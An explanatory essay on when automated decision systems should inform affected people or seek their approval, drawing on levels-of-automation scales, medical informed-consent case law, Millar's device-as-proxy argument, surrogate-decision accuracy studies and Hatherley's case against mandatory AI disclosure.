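# When automated systems must inform people or ask their approval before high-stakes decisions

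## What it means to inform, to ask and to act without asking

An automated decision system is software, along with its surrounding data and working routines, that makes or helps make decisions about people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) lists university admissions, employee screening, immigration, pre-trial detention and healthcare recommendations among the uses of such systems. Related techniques also steer cars, trigger medical implants and spend money on their owners' behalf. All these uses raise the questions of whether the person affected should be told about the decision and whether anyone must get that person's agreement first.

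Informing people means telling them that a system makes or influences a decision about them. Asking them means waiting for their answer before deciding. Either can happen without the other. A bank that explains its scoring software in detail and then refuses the loan has informed the applicant without asking for approval. A customer who clicks "agree" under ten pages of terms has given approval without learning much.

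### The people around a decision

The operator is the organisation or professional that deploys a system, such as a bank, a hospital or a doctor. The user is the person who interacts with the system or on whose behalf it acts. The affected person is the one whose body, money, rights or opportunities the decision changes, and they may never interact with the system. A third party is an affected person with no relation to the system or its operator, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

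In simple products one person fills most of these roles. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, give the example of a route-planning app, where the driver enters the destination, picks a route and then has to drive it. In their loan example, the roles are split. A bank's scoring system estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the bank uses the score to refuse the loan or set its size and interest rate. The bank is the operator, and the applicant is the affected person. The user is the employee who enters the application and reads the score, though as Tomsett and colleagues point out, senior staff will probably have decided beforehand what follows from each score, so the employee only passes the decision on. If the bank refuses a loan for a house, the sellers lose their buyer. They are third parties, who have no dealings with the bank or its software.

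Other parties are less directly involved in a decision. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which also uses a loan system as its example, distinguishes the earlier applicants whose repayment records supplied the correlations behind the score. Today's refusal does not change their lives, so they are not affected persons in this decision, though they may well have opinions about the use of their records. The company that built the software is also involved. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for decisions on detention before trial, gained an influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state.

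These distinctions matter because the people involved want different things. The applicant would like to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it. If a rule requires "human approval" without saying whose, an employee can satisfy it by clicking "confirm" on a refusal the applicant hasn't approved, which leaves the applicant no better off.

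### From silence to a yes

An operator can treat the affected person in roughly six ways, which run from the least demanding for the operator to the most.

An automated system can act without informing the people it affects. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials then examined some applications more closely than others. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, writes that the practice was unknown until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged it. The Home Office dropped the tool that August, before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

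An organization can disclose its use of an automated system after the decision, for instance in a line of the refusal letter. This takes little effort and gives the applicant grounds for an appeal, a request that a person with authority to change the decision look at it again. The organization can also disclose beforehand, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires government departments to do. An applicant who knows in advance can add information or, if there is an alternative, go elsewhere.

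A right to object goes further, because the applicant can have the decision made without the system, so the operator must keep people who can still make it. With advance permission, the person approves a class of future decisions within limits that the operator has to define and follow. With explicit approval, also known as endorsement, the person agrees to one particular decision before it takes effect. The operator has to wait for the answer and accept a refusal.

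The order is approximate. A bank might find it cheaper to collect signatures for a broad advance permission than to employ staff to assess each objector's case by hand. The treatments can also be combined, as when someone authorises a class of payments in advance and still gets a message after each one.

### The ten levels of 1978

A scale of this kind comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Murky water and signal delays made it hard for a person to guide every movement from a distance, so it made sense to hand some of the work to a computer. The scale has ten levels, which describe how much of the work the computer takes on and on what terms. The list below paraphrases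 the levels as they appear in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020).

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Chooses among those |
| 4 | Recommends a single option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after a yes | Approves or refuses |
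| 6 | Acts after a set delay unless stopped | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report | May or may not learn of it |
| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the human | Nothing |

Levels 7 to 10 differ in whether the human finds out about the action. At level 5 the system needs explicit approval before it acts, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects before a deadline. This is a large difference for anyone who is asleep, busy or unable to follow the message, because their failure to answer stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

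According to O'Reilly's online edition of Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan meant the list of levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant it as a guide to design. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan expressing surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

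In the visa case, the Home Office argued that its tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the tool automated the analysis stage and left the choice to officials. That may be accurate, but it does not answer the complaint, because the analysis determined who faced suspicion. Palmiotto adds the example of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The algorithm there did not make the final decision either, but thousands of families still fell into debt, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children in care.

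Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. Surgical robots are a counterexample because they automate a great deal and also give the surgeon finer control than before. If this is right, a system's place on the 1978 list is a poor measure of how much control people have over it.

The list also covers only the person operating the machine. It was made for undersea work, where decisions did not affect anyone's loan or liberty. If a bank uses software to decide on loans, an employee who must confirm each refusal is at level 5, but an applicant who is never told about the software is in effect at level 10. The bank can therefore truthfully report that a human approves every refusal without telling applicants that software is involved.

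Such scales have returned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps such as research or shopping. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator (here, the person directing the agent), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to sort organisations' in-house agents by risk, with more rigorous governance for the higher levels. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also includes it.

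The newer scale allows for advance permission, which the 1978 list lacks. At the approver level, users can specify before the work starts which actions will need their approval, and the agent does the rest without asking. Feng and colleagues also insist that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every step. A system's skill alone therefore doesn't settle whether it should ask. But both scales are about users, and Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. An "approval" in their sense might come from software and need not come from the affected person.

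### What makes a decision high-stakes

People don't want to approve every trivial step, so any rule about asking needs a way to pick out the decisions that matter. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may have trouble telling which ones those are. People have trouble with this too. Four features help most in identifying these decisions.

The stakes of a decision depend most obviously on how severe its effects are, and decisions of the same type can differ in severity. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research that treated a home loan as high-stakes and a holiday loan as low-stakes, though the same bank might score both with the same software. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) draws on work by Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, who emphasise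 that many low-impact decisions can add up to high stakes. For example, a filter that denies a job seeker one interview does little harm, but if forty employers use the same filter, it may shut that person out of a trade.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) argues that irreversible harm is graver because it removes the chance of repair or compensation. Shneiderman contrasts high-speed trading algorithms with pacemakers and self-driving cars. Trading algorithms have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers with good logs can often repair the damage. A pacemaker or a self-driving car acts just as fast and may do something no one can undo. Even when a harm can be corrected in principle, the affected person may be unable to get it corrected. *HALF* (2025), which presents a method for testing language models that ranks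 harms partly by how easily someone can correct them, notes that job seekers, mental health patients and people caught up in legal proceedings often lack the resources to challenge a biased decision. A formal right to appeal may therefore not make the harm reversible for them.

The third feature is legal effect, which is roughly a change to someone's rights, status or position under a contract. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers a wide range of such effects. It applies to decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, whether the system makes them or only supports them. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a project on the decision's effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and on the decision's duration and reversibility. The score places the project at one of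 four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

Such a score captures dependence on personal values less well. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the best treatment for a terminally ill patient depends on how that patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. Software or a good doctor can estimate the odds for each treatment, but neither can determine the patient's preference from a scan. Tomsett and colleagues also report disagreeing among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient counts as the decision-maker in such a case. How much a decision depends on personal values is separate from how serious its consequences are. Choosing between a quick road and a scenic one depends entirely on taste but hardly matters, while an airbag may save a life and almost every passenger wants the same thing from it. Asking gives the operator information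 that is unavailable any other way when people's values differ. Otherwise, the case for asking has to rest on something else, such as respect for the person's authority over their own body or money.

### Five cases and five views

Five cases show how these features combine. In the first, a bank's scoring system rates a home-loan applicant as a bad risk, and the bank refuses the loan. The decision is not urgent, so the bank has time to tell the applicant, to ask and to reconsider.

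A radiologist reads a patient's scan with AI software that marks suspicious areas. The patient did not choose the software and may not know about it, but its marks can influence whether the patient has a biopsy.

A software agent buys a flight with its user's money. The user wanted to save time, so asking for approval at every step would defeat the purpose. But a wrong purchase may be expensive to cancel.

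An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. The patient may already be unconscious, and the last real chance to ask for their approval was before the operation to implant the device.

When a car's software brakes or swerves to avoid a collision, it changes the risk for the passengers and for a cyclist in the next lane who has never dealt with the manufacturer.

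There are five main views on what operators owe people in such cases. The first requires the affected person's explicit approval for every high-stakes decision, as with informed consent in medicine, where patients agree to a treatment once they know what it involves. The second relies on professional judgement and lets the doctor or other responsible expert decide which tools are worth mentioning. The third requires notice and appeal, as in public administration and credit, where officials and lenders do not ask first but tell people what they decided and let them contest it. The fourth would let software act on permission given in advance and within limits, as brokers and lawyers do for their clients. The fifth calls for collective approval, which has precedents in research ethics and road safety. A committee, a regulator or the public would set the terms for everyone, because operators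 cannot always ask each person affected, such as every cyclist a car passes.

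## The case for explicit approval by the affected person

Supporters of explicit approval argue that when a decision depends on personal values, nobody else may make it for a person who is able to make it. Medical training, for example, gives doctors no authority over how a patient should weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Supporters regard building the answer into a device as a form of paternalism, which means making people's choices for them, usually for their own good. Their argument doesn't depend on people choosing well, because they hold that the choice belongs to the patient even if the patient chooses badly.

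### Informed consent in medicine

The best-known statement of the principle is Judge Benjamin Cardozo's in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. He wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait. Mary Schloendorff had entered the hospital in 1908 with a stomach complaint, and doctors found a lump. By her account, she agreed to be examined under ether but told them there must be no operation, and a surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, which the court accepted only for the purposes of the appeal.

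Schloendorff still lost her case. She had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that the surgeons were not its servants. She had also told a night nurse and the doctor who gave the ether that she wanted no operation, but in his view this did not put the hospital on notice. *Schloendorff* is therefore an odd landmark for patients' rights, and *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), which draws on the hospital's archive, notes that scholars have questioned its reputation. The LSU Law Center adds that Cardozo required surgeons only to get the patient's consent, not to explain anything first.

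The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) concerns the duty to explain. The surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain. Spence put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but did not mention it, and he told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about such a risk might put them off surgery they needed.

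Most American courts at the time judged a doctor's silence by what other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard because it would let the profession decide how much patients may know about a choice that belongs to them. It instead required doctors to disclose material information, meaning what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give weight to in accepting or refusing the treatment. Whether a risk is material depends on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may qualify. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery. The court left a new jury to decide whether Canterbury's 1% risk was material.

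In Britain, the Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and widened it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her. McLellan's policy was not to mention this risk because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was injured at birth. The lower courts had focused on the small chance of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court considered the dystocia itself, which was much more likely and also dangerous for the mother, and found that McLellan should have discussed it with Montgomery.

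Under the second branch of the British test, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. A slight risk to the fingers, for example, might matter much more to a pianist than to most people. The court therefore refused to set a percentage above which doctors must disclose a risk. It also said the duty requires dialogue, and that doctors do not fulfil it by overwhelming patients with technical detail or routinely collecting their signatures.

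Valid consent requires more than information. The patient must be able to understand the decision, which doctors call having capacity, and must make it without pressure. The patient must also have a reasonably full set of options and be free to withdraw at any time, even during the procedure. For this reason, *The Heart of the Matter* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues, 2018) describes consent as a process, in which the signature records a conversation.

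The exceptions are narrow. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent if the harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs the danger of the treatment. The D.C. Circuit said they should still try to reach a relative if time allows. Doctors may also withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. The D.C. Circuit and the court in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* both recognized that this "therapeutic" exception could defeat the disclosure rule, and both said it does not cover doctors who fear the patient will make the wrong choice. Under *Montgomery*, patients may also decline to hear about the risks.

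The British judges also answered practical objections. One was that consultations are too short for such discussions, and the judges replied that the law must oblige hurried doctors to pause. Another was that lawsuits would increase. They replied that patients who knowingly accept a risk may be less inclined to sue, though this was conjecture and their case did not rest on it. Their more fundamental answer was that respect for patients' dignity requires disclosure, even if it makes the outcome of lawsuits less predictable.

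American law gives personal values less protection in deciding compensation. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who was not told of a risk wins damages only if a prudent person in the same position, properly informed, would have refused the treatment. The judges chose this standard because they distrusted what patients say with hindsight. But a patient who would have refused for unusual personal reasons may get nothing, even though the right is supposed to protect those reasons.

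### From human proxies to devices

The courts applied the norms of consent to doctors, and Jason Millar's *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) extends them to machines. His opponents hold that technology is morally neutral, so only designers and users, not their tools, can be morally judged.

When patients cannot speak for themselves, someone else, often a relative, acts as their proxy. Good proxies set aside their own preferences and pass on what the patient would want, so an ideal proxy makes no decision at all. Millar argues that a device can also be a proxy. An active defibrillator will try to restart a heart and a deactivated one will not, so whoever chose the setting has already decided whether to resuscitate, and the device acts as that person's proxy. It carries out the patient's wishes if the patient chose the setting, but a manufacturer or doctor who chose it without asking has used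 the device to impose their own decision on the patient. Doctors and courts no longer let human proxies impose their decisions this way, and Millar sees no reason to let designers do so.

Millar argues that it is enough to treat a defibrillator as if it were a proxy when judging its design, so he needs no theory of what machines are. This seems to answer the objection that a defibrillator has no mind and so cannot be anyone's proxy. It also suggests that the argument could work without the analogy, because what matters is that the decision was made in advance by someone other than the person who has to live with it.

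His main example is a fictional patient called Jane, based on first-person accounts of life with an implanted defibrillator. Jane agreed to the implant after almost dying of a heart attack. Three years later, at a work meeting, it shocked her repeatedly while she was awake, and each shock felt like a horse's kick to the chest. Her doctors told her afterwards that the device had worked perfectly and saved her life.

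Millar's later paper, *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), continues the story. Jane now has terminal pancreatic cancer. She does not want to spend her last moments being shocked, so she asks her doctors not to restart her heart and to switch off the defibrillator. The team agrees not to resuscitate her by hand, but the doctor in charge of the device refuses to deactivate it because he thinks this would amount to helping her commit suicide. The defibrillator will therefore still deliver shocks to revive Jane as she dies.

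Real guidance supports Jane's position. The Catholic Health Association's *Implantable cardiac devices at life's end*, which discusses a consensus statement by the Heart Rhythm Society, lists imminent death and a do-not-resuscitate order among the reasons for switching off a defibrillator. It also notes that dying patients and their families may dread the shocks, and that the device can prolong dying.

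Millar concludes from the case that an implanted defibrillator must have a switch to activate or deactivate it, so that its setting can follow the patient's decision. He also argues that patients should have as much direct control over the settings as is reasonable, without burdensome procedures that would discourage or delay a change. When a setting reflects a moral choice, he prefers that users activate it explicitly, because someone who never learns of a default has not agreed to it.

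Giving patients the switch raises a safety worry, because they might turn the device off by accident, in haste or while confused. Millar accepts safeguards against accidents but objects to gatekeepers who can overrule a competent person's deliberate choice. This distinction is hard to apply, because someone has to judge whether a choice is competent and deliberate, and that person is a kind of gatekeeper. The argument is therefore stronger against the doctor who refuses Jane's considered request than for giving every patient the switch.

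Since the device cannot ask before each shock, the patient approves a setting for all future ones, so even this strict view relies on a kind of advance permission. On this view, such permission can become outdated. Jane expected to recover when she accepted the implant, but ten years later she is dying. Burton and colleagues make a similar point about software updates. A manufacturer can update thousands of implants more easily if it assumes that patients consented to everything when they received the device, but a patient whose health or wishes have since changed may not want the update. The researchers call informed consent "deliberately inefficient" and consider the inefficiency vital, since some savings are possible only if nobody asks each person.

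### Hard cases and routine ones

Millar's 2016 paper separates hard moral cases from routine ones to identify the decisions that need the user's answer. He takes the idea of a hard case from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In such a case, each option is better in some respects and worse in others, and there seems to be no fact about which is better overall. Designers should not settle hard cases without the user.

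Intensive-care nursing serves as the example for routine decisions. Once a patient has consented to a course of treatment, the nurse can choose among many drugs and ways of giving them without asking again, as long as each choice meets the accepted standard of care. If the course of treatment changes, the staff must ask the patient or the patient's proxy again. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* calls the nurse's freedom acceptable paternalism. On this account, explicit approval applies to decisions that depend on values, and one approval can cover the technical steps that follow.

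The tool itself is a form for design teams. It prompts them to describe a user's situation, the designer's own interests, the possible harms, and how a human in the machine's role would be expected to behave. The team then considers four responses, which give the user progressively more control:

- give the user minimal information and let designers, experts or policymakers decide how the device behaves;
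- give detailed information but leave the decision with them;
- give detailed information and let the user choose the setting in consultation with experts;
- give detailed information and let the user control the setting alone.

Scrutiny should be proportional to the potential harm, so a small risk does not need a panel of ethicists.

Millar fills in the form for Mia, an alcoholic who is recovering at home from a bad fall. Her care robot decides that she has drunk enough and refuses to fetch more alcohol. The designers have reasons for this limit, including their own legal liability. But a home nurse would advise Mia to drink less rather than ration her drinks, so Millar finds only the last two responses acceptable. As a safeguard, he would allow the robot to set Mia a task to check that, without her injury, she would be sober enough to get up and fetch the drink herself.

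Many people will find this example less convincing than Jane's. Addiction may weaken a person's capacity to give valid consent, and although the form prompts designers to note vulnerabilities such as mental illness, it has no separate test of capacity. Millar offers the example to illustrate the method and says the tool still needs to be validated in real design work. He also cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative in which 77% of participants denied that engineers have the moral authority to decide how a car should act in an unavoidable crash. Participants split almost evenly on whether users or lawmakers should decide instead, so the poll gives little support for individual approval, even though it counts against letting designers decide.

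### A right to refuse AI in medical care

Diagnostic software is a harder case for this view than Jane's defibrillator. The defibrillator acts on her body, while the software only influences what a doctor recommends. The patient can still decline the treatment, so it is not obvious that anyone has taken a decision away from them.

Ploug and Holm, in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, argue that patients should be able to withdraw from the use of AI in their care. They give three grounds: doctors help patients form preferences and values and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society. The last ground does not depend on the patient's own treatment, so someone could accept that a tool is accurate and still refuse it, for instance out of fear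 that doctors will lose their skills.

A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but rejects this defence of it. If the right protects only rational interests, somebody has to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion is rational. The criticism has force because patients do not ordinarily need good reasons to refuse treatment. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), which looks at AI in a British clinical pathway, notes that patients can refuse treatment on any ground, including distrust of AI. It is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of their tissue, since the law has traditionally left sample processing to professionals.

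The right to refuse is also weaker than explicit approval, because doctors can use AI on a patient who stays silent. Ploug has since gone further, as lead author of a commentary that calls for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to seek a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. The proposal for a second opinion goes back to *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022). A second opinion would help patients who don't object to AI but doubt its conclusion about them.

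Patients cannot use any of these rights if they do not know that AI is involved. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) found no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions in the law of the European Union or the Council of Europe, and no clear duty on doctors to disclose each use of AI. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who would let doctors decide whether to disclose their use of AI, denies that a patient's right to refuse it implies a duty to disclose it.

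Refusal also becomes harder to honour as AI spreads through a hospital. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) gives advice on treating patients who do not want their doctors to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It recommends that doctors find out what the patient objects to, disclose where a model contributes materially to care, and work out which uses they can safely avoid. Doctors should then explain the alternatives and their drawbacks, such as a slower review of the case. Under this advice, hospitals need not run a complete second service without AI. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the right to refuse depend on a hospital's resources, and a strict believer in explicit approval would not accept that condition for surgery.

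### When the affected person cannot answer

A patient in a coma cannot give explicit approval. If the patient left no written instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next of kin. In most of the United States, surrogates are supposed to use "substituted judgment", meaning they make the decision the patient would have made. Supporters of explicit approval can accept this as the closest available thing to the patient's own answer, though how close it comes is a factual question.

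*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), reports a similar median of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. However, it includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with more accurate predictions.

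High percentages can mislead here. A study of strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), presented 200 pairs with a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted a yes. If one matched these patients and surrogates at random, they would agree in about 95.1% of cases (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, called kappa, divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible one:

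(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The surrogates mostly knew what people in general want but showed little knowledge of how their own relative differed. Assuming that everyone wants the drug would have given the right answer 195 times.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) proposed using a computer to estimate how likely a patient was to want a treatment. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, education and religion, and the computer would base its estimate on surveys of similar people. They had no such data yet, so they tested a crude rule based on American opinion polls. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able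 to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%.

The tie is impressive for a rule that uses no information about the individual. But Shalowitz and colleagues could test only some of the scenarios, and they suspect these were easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%. They also had to decide for themselves whether vague prognoses were hopeful or hopeless. They expected more data to make a predictor more accurate than relatives, which is plausible, but this test did not show it.

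If a computer could predict what a patient would want better than any relative could, would its prediction that the patient would agree count as the patient's approval? One argument in favour is that surrogates have their authority because they are supposed to know what the patient would want, so the same reasoning favours a more accurate computer. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, think the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgment, which would leave human surrogates with no special claim on this ground either.

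The argument against treating a prediction as approval is that only the person affected can give approval. In *Montgomery*, McLellan correctly predicted that women who knew the risk would choose a caesarean, but this did not excuse her from asking. Millar likewise holds that it is paternalistic to leave users out of a decision even if the setting matches their preferences. This argument seems decisive for patients who can answer. For those who cannot, the only alternatives are other people's guesses or judgements, so a good prediction may be the best evidence available, although it is not consent.

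A small study suggests that surrogates do not see their role as merely finding out what the patient wants. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but a major theme was that surrogates, rather than those preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use such a tool because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

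Shalowitz and colleagues describe three ways to use a predictor: as advice to the surrogate, as a replacement for the surrogate, or as an option that people choose for themselves while they are well. The third fits best with explicit approval. People could state in an advance directive, which records their wishes for future care, whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide. Those who chose the predictor would have approved the method, though not the particular decision. But many people never complete a directive, and doctors treating them would still have to choose between a relative's guess and the predictor's.

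## The case for leaving disclosure to professional judgement

Doctors use many sources to make a diagnosis that they never mention to the patient, such as textbooks, journal articles and what they remember from medical school. Defenders of professional judgement see AI software as another such source. In their view, the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and must explain the illness, the treatment options and the risks to the patient, but need not name every tool that contributed.

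Some patients see no need for doctors to tell them about the software they use. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed patients and doctors at a hospital in Liège, Belgium. One patient said of the doctor's software, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", and added that he does not ask plumbers about their tools either. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, where a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The same participant raised the example of doctors on call who look something up at night. A patient might be in more danger if the doctor didn't look it up than if the doctor didn't mention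 doing so.

Under this view, doctors decide whether to tell patients about the tools behind their advice, but they must still get consent for treatment. A doctor who recommends a biopsy must explain the biopsy and its material risks, whether or not software prompted the recommendation.

### Hatherley's reply to four arguments

Joshua Hatherley (2024) defends this position in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He argues against what he calls the "disclosure thesis", the claim that it is morally wrong for doctors to use machine learning without telling their patients. He leaves open whether telling patients would be wise or admirable. He also limits his case to software that advises doctors, rather than surgical robots, and to "locked" systems, which stop learning before they reach the clinic.

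The first argument for the thesis is that AI exposes patients to risks they should know about. Attackers can alter an image so that software misreads it, a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and many tools perform worse for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the danger of attacks is exaggerated. People who tamper with medical images are more likely to be after insurance money, simple detectors are good at spotting altered images, and hospitals don't warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. He takes unreliable tools more seriously but considers a warning the wrong remedy, because agreeing to the use of an unreliable tool doesn't make patients safer. The hospital should instead restrict the tool or stop using it until it has audited the tool for bias and tested it on its own patients without acting on the results.

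The argument from rights relies on Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI, which patients cannot use if nobody tells them AI is involved. Hatherley replies that no such right exists, at least where a doctor only takes advice from the software. Ploug and Holm derive the right from a right to act on rational concerns about the future of society. But patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control the cost of treatment, and this gives them no right to treatment outside it. And once machine learning is part of every X-ray and MRI machine, a hospital could honour refusals only by maintaining a second set of equipment. These are stronger objections to an unlimited right to refuse than to disclosure. A patient who learns that a hospital reads scans with AI may be able to go elsewhere or seek a second opinion, even if the hospital has no alternative to offer.

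The third argument is that the use of AI is material information. Jessica Findley and her co-authors, whom Hatherley discusses, hold that a fact is probably material if many patients would change their decision on hearing it. Hatherley replies that AI plays the same role as other sources that doctors need not disclose, such as vague memories of lectures and the outcomes of the doctor's last 30 patients (examples he takes from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen). He also argues that patients' reactions don't settle what doctors must disclose. Many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He adds that research has found distrust of algorithms, but not of doctors who consult them. Finally, he regards such distrust as an irrational bias, which the law's "reasonable patient" would not share.

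The comparison with the gay doctor is weak because software, unlike a doctor's private life, affects the diagnosis and has no privacy to protect. The reply about irrational distrust works only for tools that have proved themselves, since patients can reasonably be wary of a tool that nobody has tested on people like them. According to *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025), Cohen himself thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest where the doctor has no good grounds for believing the AI's recommendation. Under the second branch of the British test in *Montgomery*, doctors must also consider what the particular patient cares about, so silence would be harder to justify if the patient has asked about AI.

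The argument from autonomy is that software has values built into it that some patients don't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that prolong life over those that make it more comfortable. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, is designed to control blood sugar, though this can increase the risk of dangerously low levels. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain such preferences too, and that the doctor still discusses the options with the patient. As he says, this depends on the doctor knowing which values the software contains, and busy doctors may not know. Other critics worry that doctors cannot explain a diagnosis that came from opaque software. Hatherley doubts that the problem is so severe, and adds that disclosure would not solve it, since a doctor who discloses the software still cannot explain its answer.

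### Biased software and biased doctors

Hatherley accuses his opponents of a double standard on algorithmic bias. Doctors have implicit biases about race, gender and social class that harm some patients, and nobody expects them to disclose these before a consultation. He therefore sees no reason to require disclosure of bias in software.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that biased software is more dangerous than biased doctors because its workings are opaque and because people become less watchful of automated systems over time. Ploug and Holm point to the checks on biased doctors, such as ethics training, teamwork, malpractice suits and fear for their reputations. Hatherley answers Kiener with research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to trust one's own judgement over an algorithm's advice, which is most common among experts. He answers Ploug and Holm that the checks on doctors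 work poorly and that many of them also apply to software. Northpointe, for example, faced lawsuits and lost much of its reputation over alleged racial bias in its COMPAS software.

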